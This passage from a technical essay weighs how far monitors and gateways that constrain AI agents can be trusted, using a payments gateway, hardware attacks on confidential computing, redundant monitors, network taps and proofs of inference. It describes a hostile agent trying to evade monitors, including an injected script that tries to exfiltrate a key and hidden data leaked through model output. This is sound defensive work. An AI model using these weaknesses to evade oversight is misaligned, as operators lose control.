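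The paper puts hardware tampering out of scope and gives Rowhammer as an example. This exclusion fits awkwardly with the rest of the threat model, in which the attacker is the agent, because a program can carry out a Rowhammer attack. The paper also argues that speculative-execution attacks are less of a concern because no other customer shares the machine's memory. But the agent shares that memory with the gateway, since the design runs both on one machine.

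Ciliberto and colleagues offer a mathematical theorem for their Airlock, the program that checks a proof before each tool call. The theorem rests on seven assumptions. None of them names the processor, but at least two can't hold without a working one:

- Execution follows the specified algorithm. The researchers give an example of how this could fail, in which something replaces a call's input after the Airlock has checked the proof.
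- The agent affects the system only through calls that the Airlock selects. This rules out any influence through other channels, such as shared memory.

An agent that could flip bits in the Airlock's memory would violate the isolation assumption, so the theorem, though still true, wouldn't apply to that machine. The paper's subtitle, "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break", is accurate only for machines that meet the theorem's assumptions.

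Ciliberto and colleagues also write that anyone may host an Airlock, because "the parties check what runs, not who runs it". TEE.fail and DDRop show that this is too optimistic, since a host who opens the server can forge the evidence that the parties check. An Airlock run by a third party that both sides trust, which Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest, is safer. They propose listing every assumption in a tree and marking whether the parties have proved it, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk or accepted it. The processor could have its own branch in that tree, with separate entries for the chip maker and whoever guards the server room.

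Hempel and colleagues run the agent in a small virtual machine and put their monitor, Kairos, outside it on the host. Every file change and network request has to go through the monitor, whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. If the policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the monitor holds it while the agent continues. In the paper's example, a web guide leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. The monitor keeps the script in a temporary copy of the files. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and a language model that reviews the held actions discards the script.

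The design is meant to guarantee that every outside effect passes the monitor, that nothing becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nothing the monitor refuses gets out. These guarantees hold even against a fully hostile agent, provided that the host and the monitor are correct and the agent does not escape the virtual machine. The researchers describe the virtual machine's boundary as hardware-enforced but do not list the processor separately among the things they trust. The processor presumably counts as part of the host.

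If the payments company used Kairos on a rented server, it would also have to trust the cloud provider's administrators, who control the host. Kairos protects the host from the agent, but it doesn't protect a virtual machine's contents from the host as a confidential virtual machine does. The attack results don't test the virtual machine's boundary, which the researchers replaced with an adapter because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory. The 2.7 percent figure therefore measures how well the monitor decides and doesn't show how a hardware failure would affect a real deployment.

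*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim. It proposes a security layer that controls an agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions. Before a tool starts, the layer works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and loads that list into the operating system's kernel. The limits also apply to any program the tool starts. The abstract calls the resulting boundary "architecturally non-bypassable".

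The paper's security analysis assumes that an attacker can't get around the three interfaces through which the agent reaches its model, tools and storage, and leaves the operator to ensure this. To that extent, the claim that nobody can bypass the boundary is an assumption rather than a result. Zou and colleagues list trusted software and cryptography but no trusted hardware, and they exclude physical attacks, side channels and a compromised host kernel.

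The design includes a trusted execution environment only as an optional place to keep the agent's identity key. This should stop an attacker who controls the host from copying the key, but it wouldn't stop them from changing the list of permitted files, because the kernel that enforces the list is outside the environment.

| Design | What it trusts | How it treats the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | The operating system's kernel and the compiler that isolates agents | Excludes tampering, including Rowhammer |
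| Ciliberto and colleagues | The proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools | Leaves it implicit in the assumptions about execution and isolation |
| Hempel and colleagues | The isolation layer, the monitor and the host | Doesn't list the processor separately |
| Zou and colleagues | An identity registry, a local security program, three interfaces, part of the host's kernel and standard cryptography | Doesn't list it, and excludes physical attacks |

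A paper about planted instructions can reasonably assume a working computer, so these omissions aren't necessarily mistakes. They become a problem when a buyer takes "for every agent" or "non-bypassable" to cover the server as well.

### The payments gateway against four adversaries

To see what the payments company can rely on, suppose it has followed the precautions so far. Its gateway runs in an attested confidential virtual machine with up-to-date firmware. The policy file is part of the measurement, the key service releases a bank credential that expires after a day, and the agent's programs run on another server. Four properties matter to the company:

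- Blocking: no payment that breaks the rules reaches the bank.
- Secrecy: nobody outside the gateway and the key service learns the bank credential.
- Logging: nobody can change or remove the record of a decision without the company noticing.
- Shutdown: the company can stop all payments when it wants to.

Even if the agent is hostile, the gateway can block payments and keep the credential secret, as long as its rules are right and it has no exploitable bug. The agent can request any payment, but it never holds the credential. Shutdown also still works, because the agent can't pay anyone once the company has switched off the gateway.

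Logging needs more care. The gateway in *Governed MCP* adds a hash of the previous record to each new one, so a changed record no longer matches the ones after it. But the chain starts over whenever the machine restarts, and the gateway holds up to about 30,000 of the newest records in memory before writing them to disk. An agent that could crash a gateway like this might erase the evidence of what it had just done. Saving to disk at every decision would take about a millisecond each time, which the paper considers too slow for its system. A payments gateway handles far fewer requests, so it has time to save each record before it sends the payment.

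The **cloud administrator** controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but can't enter the server room. On patched machines, the administrator shouldn't be able to change the gateway's code or read its memory directly, although attacks such as SKYFALL may leak fragments of data. The 1,000-euro limit on a single payment therefore still holds, unless the administrator knows of a flaw that the chip maker hasn't fixed.

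A daily limit is weaker because an administrator can reset the running total. Suppose the gateway saves the day's total on an encrypted disk. The administrator copies the disk in the morning, when the total is 0, waits until the gateway has paid out 1,000 euros, and then restarts it from the copy. The copy's encryption and signatures are genuine because the gateway wrote the data itself, so the gateway accepts the copy and counts from 0 again. To prevent this, the company has to keep the latest total somewhere the administrator doesn't control, such as the key service.

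The administrator can also delete log files or cut the gateway's connection to the log. To protect its records, the company can have the gateway hold each payment until a separate server confirms that it has stored the log entry. The administrator could still stop payments by cutting that connection, but couldn't get a payment through without leaving a record.

Shutdown has a similar problem. The administrator can switch the server off at any time, but can also block the company's order to stop. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, for a related problem, a lease that expires unless the Airlock renews it. The daily credential works like a lease, but the bank has to reject it once it expires. The gateway can't be relied on to do this if its clock comes from the host, because the administrator could set the clock back. If the company can't wait for the credential to expire, it can ask the bank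 to cancel it immediately.

Blocking and secrecy are no longer guaranteed against a technician with physical access. If the technician attaches a board to the memory bus and controls the host's software, perhaps through an accomplice, they could extract a signing key or make the processor report a false measurement. The key service would then send the bank credential to the technician's own program, which has no payment rules. Neither Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode nor a list of approved processors prevents this.

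Log entries that reached another server before the attack are safe. Later entries are weak evidence, since anyone with the right key can sign a false one. Shutdown works only through the bank.

The chip supplier could hide a function in the processor that defeats everything the server does to protect blocking, secrecy and logging, and the attestation reports would look normal. The supplier would still need a way to trigger the function and collect the result. On a shared cloud server, it could do both by renting a virtual machine and running its own program next to the gateway, which is an argument for reserving a whole server. Here too, the company can keep earlier log entries elsewhere and have the bank cancel the credential.

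| Adversary | Blocking | Secrecy | Logging | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Survives | Survives | Survives if the gateway saves each record before paying | Survives |
| Cloud administrator | Survives on patched machines, if the daily total is stored elsewhere | Mostly survives | Survives for records held elsewhere | Survives through the bank |
| Technician | Fails | Fails | Survives only for earlier records held elsewhere | Survives through the bank |
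| Chip supplier | May fail | May fail | Survives only for earlier records held elsewhere | Survives through the bank |

The technician and the chip supplier can do similar damage, but the technician is more likely to do it. Researchers have built the technician's tools and demonstrated them on current servers, while nobody has reported the supplier's attack outside research. The company should therefore put more effort into finding out who can enter the server room than into looking for trojans.

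Shutdown still works in every case because the bank can carry it out without the server's help. Shutting down can't recover money that has already gone, so the company also needs to notice the problem quickly.

### Combining the assumptions

The gateway's guarantee depends on several assumptions at once, and a company may be fairly confident of each without realising how much doubt they leave together. Suppose it relies on five:

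- The processor and its firmware isolate the virtual machine properly.
- Nobody has copied a signing key from a genuine chip.
- Nobody has tampered with the server.
- The gateway's code and rules do what the company wants.
- The bank accepts payment orders only from this gateway.

Suppose each of the five has a 99 percent chance of holding for the coming year, a figure invented to show the arithmetic, not to estimate the real risk. The chance that all five hold depends on whether they tend to fail together.

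Imagine 100 possible versions of the coming year, all equally likely. Each assumption fails in one of them. If the five failures fall in five different years, 95 years remain in which everything holds. If they all fall in the same year, 99 remain. In general,

1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ 1 − (the largest q)

where qᵢ is the chance that assumption i fails. When the sum of the qs is more than 1, the lower limit is simply 0. For the five assumptions, the joint probability is between 95 and 99 percent. If they are independent, it is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 percent, which is close to the bottom of the range.

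In practice, the assumptions aren't independent. A single break-in at AMD, for example, could defeat both the isolation and key assumptions. If each assumption's probability of failing is fixed, failures that tend to coincide make it more likely that all the assumptions hold, but they also make a backup less useful if it depends on the same supplier.

Trusting suppliers involves many separate assumptions, and a long list of assumptions can reduce confidence quickly. The nine parties behind the gateway and the four kinds of trust (honesty, competence, key custody and freedom from compulsion) give 36 combinations. If each had a 99 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the probability that all of them held would be about 70 percent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 64 to 99 percent. Some of the combinations don't apply, since a packager may hold no keys, for example.

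One weak assumption can matter more than all the others combined. Suppose the company knows little about the data centre, so it gives the assumption about tampering only an 80 percent chance of holding and each of the other four 99 percent. The probability that all five hold then can't be higher than 80 percent, and is about 77 percent if they are independent. Raising each of the other four to 99.9 percent would bring it only to 79.7 percent, so the company would do better to find out who has keys to the room.

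These figures describe the company's grounds for relying on the guarantee. The chance of losing money should be smaller, because an assumption can fail without anyone exploiting it. For example, a signing key might leak to someone who has never heard of the payments company. The difference shrinks when an attacker is targeting the company, because that person will look for the assumption that is easiest to break.

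### Rewriting a claim that goes too far

Wu and colleagues give a good example of how to state a conditional guarantee. They list what their design doesn't establish, including complete mediation and correct outcomes in the outside world, and say that these depend on explicit assumptions about the deployment. The claim by Zou and colleagues that their boundary is "architecturally non-bypassable" could be rewritten in the same way:

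A tool, and any program it starts, can use only the files and network addresses on its list. This restriction holds provided that the host's kernel and processor enforce the list correctly and the agent has no other credentials or connections. It doesn't protect against attackers who control the host's kernel or can physically tamper with the machine.

The payments company might be tempted to tell its customers that its agent "cannot make a payment above 1,000 euros". Its hardware supports a longer statement:

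> As long as the server runs approved software and recent enough firmware, the gateway will not send the bank a payment order above 1,000 euros, whatever the agent requests or the cloud provider's administrators do through software. This assumes that our code applies the limit correctly, that the processor has no hidden function or unknown flaw that defeats its isolation, and that nobody has copied a signing key from a genuine chip or tampered with the server. The limit covers all our payments only if the bank accepts orders from this gateway alone.

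## Ways to depend less on any one supplier

That longer statement would be easier to defend if it relied on fewer assumptions. The company could move the gateway into its own building, require two different machines to approve each payment, or have an outsider check what the machines did. Each option removes an assumption about a supplier but adds a new one, and some reveal a bad payment only after the money has gone.

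### Owning the hardware

In 2000, Microsoft's Scott Culp published ten "immutable laws" of security. Under the third, a computer is no longer yours if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. TEE.fail and DDRop are recent examples. The Unmitigated Risk post points out that the law benefits whoever holds the hardware. Someone carrying a smart card has physical access to it that a distant attacker lacks.

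If the payments company runs the gateway on its own server in a locked room, it no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators and technicians. It still has to trust the chip maker, the foundry and the board maker. It also has to trust its own staff and locks, and install firmware updates promptly. A small company may well guard a room less carefully than Google does. The approach is mature, since companies ran their own servers long before they rented them.

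Owning the server helps only the owner. If the company's customers want proof that its agent can't overpay, they have to trust the company not to tamper with the server, because it is now the operator with physical access to the hardware.

A company can depend less on one supplier without moving everything elsewhere. One post describes work on a certificate authority, a service that issues the certificates computers use to identify themselves. The policy checks run in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, but the signing keys stay in a separate hardware security module whose attestation traces back to another manufacturer, Marvell. An attacker inside Amazon might interfere with the enclave but couldn't copy the keys from it. The certificates also expire after seven days, which limits the damage from one issued wrongly.

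The payments company could copy this by keeping the bank credential in a module in its own office and having the rented gateway send it orders to sign. An attacker who took over the gateway couldn't steal the credential, but could still get the module to sign an order for 900,000 euros. The post describes the same limit in Apple's laptops, where malware with full control can't extract a key from the security chip but can have the chip use the key. The company should check each amount against the ceiling again on its own hardware. A small, simple computer beside the module could do this, because the comparison takes a few lines of code.

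### Agreement between different machines

The company would then have two monitors, perhaps an AMD machine in the cloud and an Intel machine in the office, and could arrange for the bank to pay only when both have approved an order. An attacker would have to defeat both, so the company would only have to assume that the two machines don't fail together. The bank should check both approvals itself, because a computer that merged them into one could also forge them.

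How much this helps depends on why the machines fail. Suppose each monitor wrongly approves 1 percent of forbidden payments. If the failures are independent, both approve 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's failures have a cause that affects both. That cause alone lets through 0.1 percent of forbidden payments, and the remaining failures coincide only by chance:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

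This is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent failures. A third monitor with the same shared cause would add very little:

| Monitors that must all approve | Failures per million forbidden payments, if independent | Failures per million, if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three | 1 | 1,001 |

The one-tenth figure is invented, and an attacker will go looking for whatever the machines share. Some likely candidates are:

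- Foundries. TSMC in Taiwan makes AMD's server processors, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's own processors, so one corrupt employee there might be able to alter several brands. Pairing AMD with Intel mostly avoids this, because Intel makes most of its server processors itself.
- Licensed designs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all base their own server processors on designs from Arm. A flaw in an Arm core could therefore appear in three companies' chips.
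- Similar engineering choices. AMD and Intel both use deterministic memory encryption, so TEE.fail worked on both without any common supplier.
- The gateway's own software. If both machines run the same program, a bug that loses the daily total will affect both. Separate teams can write separate versions, but a forged invoice that satisfies the payment rules will still pass.

Requiring two machines to agree also makes payments less reliable. If each machine is down 1 percent of the time, at unrelated times, payments stop about 2 percent of the time.

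*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the idea to an AI agreement between rival states. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would examine evidence from a data centre. The clusters would have separate supply chains, hardware and software, and no finding would leave the room until all of them agreed. Cankaya acknowledges that the arrangement's security depends on the clusters not sharing vulnerabilities.

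Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already compare the outputs of redundant computers, but Cankaya notes that they do so mostly to survive accidental faults. There is much less experience with using this method against sabotage. SAFER PATH, a research system that Cankaya cites, was designed for physically different processors to check one another, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

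### Checks outside the chip

An outside observer can avoid some of these problems by watching what enters and leaves a machine. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI agreements:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

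Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, and judging by the arithmetic for the monitors, that independence seems to matter more than the number of layers. The chips in a network tap could come from the same foundry as those in the machines it monitors, whereas a whistleblower doesn't depend on a foundry. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need relatively little preparation, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research has progressed substantially.

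Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, present a design for a network tap called the Secure Gateway Device. It has the same lead author as the MIRI draft, so the two aren't independent support for the idea. An auditor wants to know whether a data centre's operator has done undeclared AI work and sent out the results. The operator doesn't want to show the auditor any customer data or model weights. The device sits on every line between the data centre and the outside world, and works as follows:

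1. Tap. All traffic in and out passes through the device, ideally at a point where the data centre has already removed the outer encryption.
2. Scrub. Each packet has header fields, such as port numbers, whose values the operator could choose so as to spell out a message. The device overwrites them with random values that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. If the operator's bits are 1011 and the auditor's are 0110, writing a 1 wherever they differ gives 1101.
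3. Re-time. The device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
4. Hash. A processor that the auditor trusts hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends the auditor only the hashes.
5. Split. A passive optical splitter on that line gives the operator a copy of the same light. The operator recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went to the auditor.
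6. Challenge. The auditor keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work really produces it.

The splitter replaces a chip that both sides would otherwise have to trust. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. It has no circuits that could hide a trojan. The rest of the device contains processors, but each side relies only on its own and watches the output of the other's, so neither has to inspect chips for hidden changes.

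In exchange, the auditor has to assume that every signal leaves through the device. A radio transmitter hidden in a server or a signal sent along the power cables would bypass it. The auditor would therefore need guards, cable inspections and sensors around the whole site. Cankaya thinks these measures could keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but that eliminating them would be much harder.

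A model's output text can also carry hidden information, because the checks in the last step have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. With 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. A 256-bit secret key would need only about 2,600 tokens, or a few pages of text. The device is therefore meant to stop bulk theft and couldn't protect something as small as the bank credential.

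The Secure Gateway Device is a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Most of the individual parts exist. Stock exchanges already tap and timestamp traffic similarly, and other researchers have scrubbed packet headers at full network speed. Nobody has yet shown that the complete device works against a skilled opponent.

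### How many records to check

The auditor doesn't have to challenge every record. The formula for sampling chips from a batch applies here too. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one record in a thousand is false and the auditor makes 3,200 challenges. The auditor has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent. This holds whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion, which makes sampling attractive for large sites.

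The formula holds only if checks detect every false record they examine. If they detect only half, the overall chance of detection falls to about 80 percent. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it, even if it hides a payment of 900,000 euros.

### Re-running the work

The secure facility can check a record by repeating the computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, but called such a data centre "a tall order". Cankaya's three clusters are an attempt to avoid needing one.

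Cankaya also proposes a way to use fast GPUs that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives the GPU the inputs to replay, then compares its result with the answer the operator claims to have got. The GPU never receives the claimed answer, so a compromised one can't just repeat it. But if the original GPU and the replay GPU have the same flaw, they may produce the same wrong answer, so the replay hardware should come from a different supplier.

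Using a different supplier makes exact replay harder. Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a tiny difference like this can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

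*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how outputs can differ between types of GPU even with the same weights, prompt and software. They can also differ with the batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU processes together. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 inferences repeated on the same input matched the original word for word.

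Engineers can make the additions run in a fixed order, but this slows inference. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, but lost about 61.5 percent of throughput. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later cut the loss to about 34 percent. According to *LLM-42* (2026), SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, now both offer fixed-order inference.

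Replay can also work for training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports an exact match on all 2,100 fine-tuning steps that its researchers re-ran, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

These methods mostly work when the replay hardware is the same as the original. To compare chips from different suppliers, the operator could serve a model that computes only with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical output across different hardware this way. Cankaya would instead let the operator keep its usual arithmetic and log details such as the batch size and software versions, so that the auditor's software can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has built such an emulator for one small model but hasn't yet made it efficient.

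A looser check, such as the one in *DiFR* (2025), accepts small numerical differences and looks for statistical signs of a different model or setting. The operator doesn't have to slow anything down, but the tolerance leaves room for 0.1 bits of hidden data per token.

### Proofs that don't depend on the machine

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret parts. The provider of a model first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, and then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it from that prompt. It is practically impossible to construct a valid proof of a false claim, even with sabotaged hardware, so users can check that an answer was computed correctly without trusting the provider, its chips or its firmware. The machine that runs the model still sees the prompt, however, and could leak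 it.

The person checking the proof also needs a working computer. But checking takes little enough computation for an ordinary processor, so the payments company could repeat the check on several machines from different makers.

The company Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

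| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds, without a GPU |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

A user waits longer than the proving speed suggests. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method that shares the model's name, puts FlashProve's time to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt at 58.8 seconds. Including the time to check the proof, a one-word verdict on an invoice would take about 80 seconds. That would be too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for an invoice due in 30 days.

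Proving times have been falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second, while zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 30.2. Newer hardware explains part of the difference.

Proving only a sample of requests makes the remaining computation manageable for a large operator. At 58.8 seconds each, 3,200 proofs would take one H100 about 52 hours. Cankaya calculated that, even with zkLLM's older and slower proofs, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs in a day to show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. Re-running a request still takes far less computation than proving it, but the facility that re-runs it has to see the private data.

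The more serious problem is that FlashProve's proofs cover at most 1,024 tokens, and only for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random choices, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Most providers serve models in floating-point arithmetic and often choose words partly at random, so the proof may not match the answer a customer receives. Many invoices with their attached emails would also exceed 1,024 tokens.

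In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) tries to prove the floating-point computation that a provider really runs. The provider commits to a record of the computation and then proves only random samples of it. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that secretly switch to a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even that isn't strict enough for the invoice checker, because a provider could reverse the verdict by changing one word, "forged" to "genuine", at the end of a long answer.

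Other researchers accept weaker evidence in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needed 388 seconds, but it opens only a sampled path through the network. All of these systems are research prototypes.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the model's answer. It could show that the invoice checker returned "forged", but a faulty gateway could still pay the invoice.

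### Detection and prevention

The payments company wants to stop a bad payment, while most outside checks are designed to find one later. Detection after the fact suits an agreement between states. Cankaya's draft relies on deterrence, which works when the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. A government that runs thousands of undeclared jobs risks exposure with each one and would still be around to face the consequences. A thief who has moved 900,000 euros abroad may not be deterred by an audit next month.

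| Approach | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds | Maturity | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the hardware | The cloud operator is trustworthy | The company's own staff and locks are good enough | In wide use | Before the payment |
| Two different machines | Each machine works correctly | They rarely fail together | Common against accidents, little tested against sabotage | Before |
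| Secure Gateway Device | Both sides trust the same chip | No signal leaves by another route | Untested design | After |
| Sampled re-running | The original machine worked correctly | The replay is exact, and its cluster is secure | Exact replay works in tests | After |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The machine that ran the model worked correctly | The proof covers the model actually in use | Research prototypes | Before, if the payment waits for it |

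Delaying payments can let a company prevent thefts instead of only detecting them. If the bank holds each payment for a day, the company can re-check it on a different machine and cancel it if the results differ. Instant payments don't leave time for this. The re-check should use the original invoice, taken from a source the gateway can't alter. The company would have to re-check every payment, since a sample would miss most single thefts, but this is easy for a company with 200 payments a day.

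The bank is probably the best second monitor for the ceiling itself. Many banks let a business customer set a transfer limit, and the company could set one of 1,000 euros that the gateway's credential can't raise. An attacker who controlled the gateway's processor, memory and signing key would still have to get past a different organisation's computers. The bank can't judge whether an invoice is genuine, so this protects only the rules it can check. It also works only for actions that have to pass through another institution, as payments do, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files on the company's own server.
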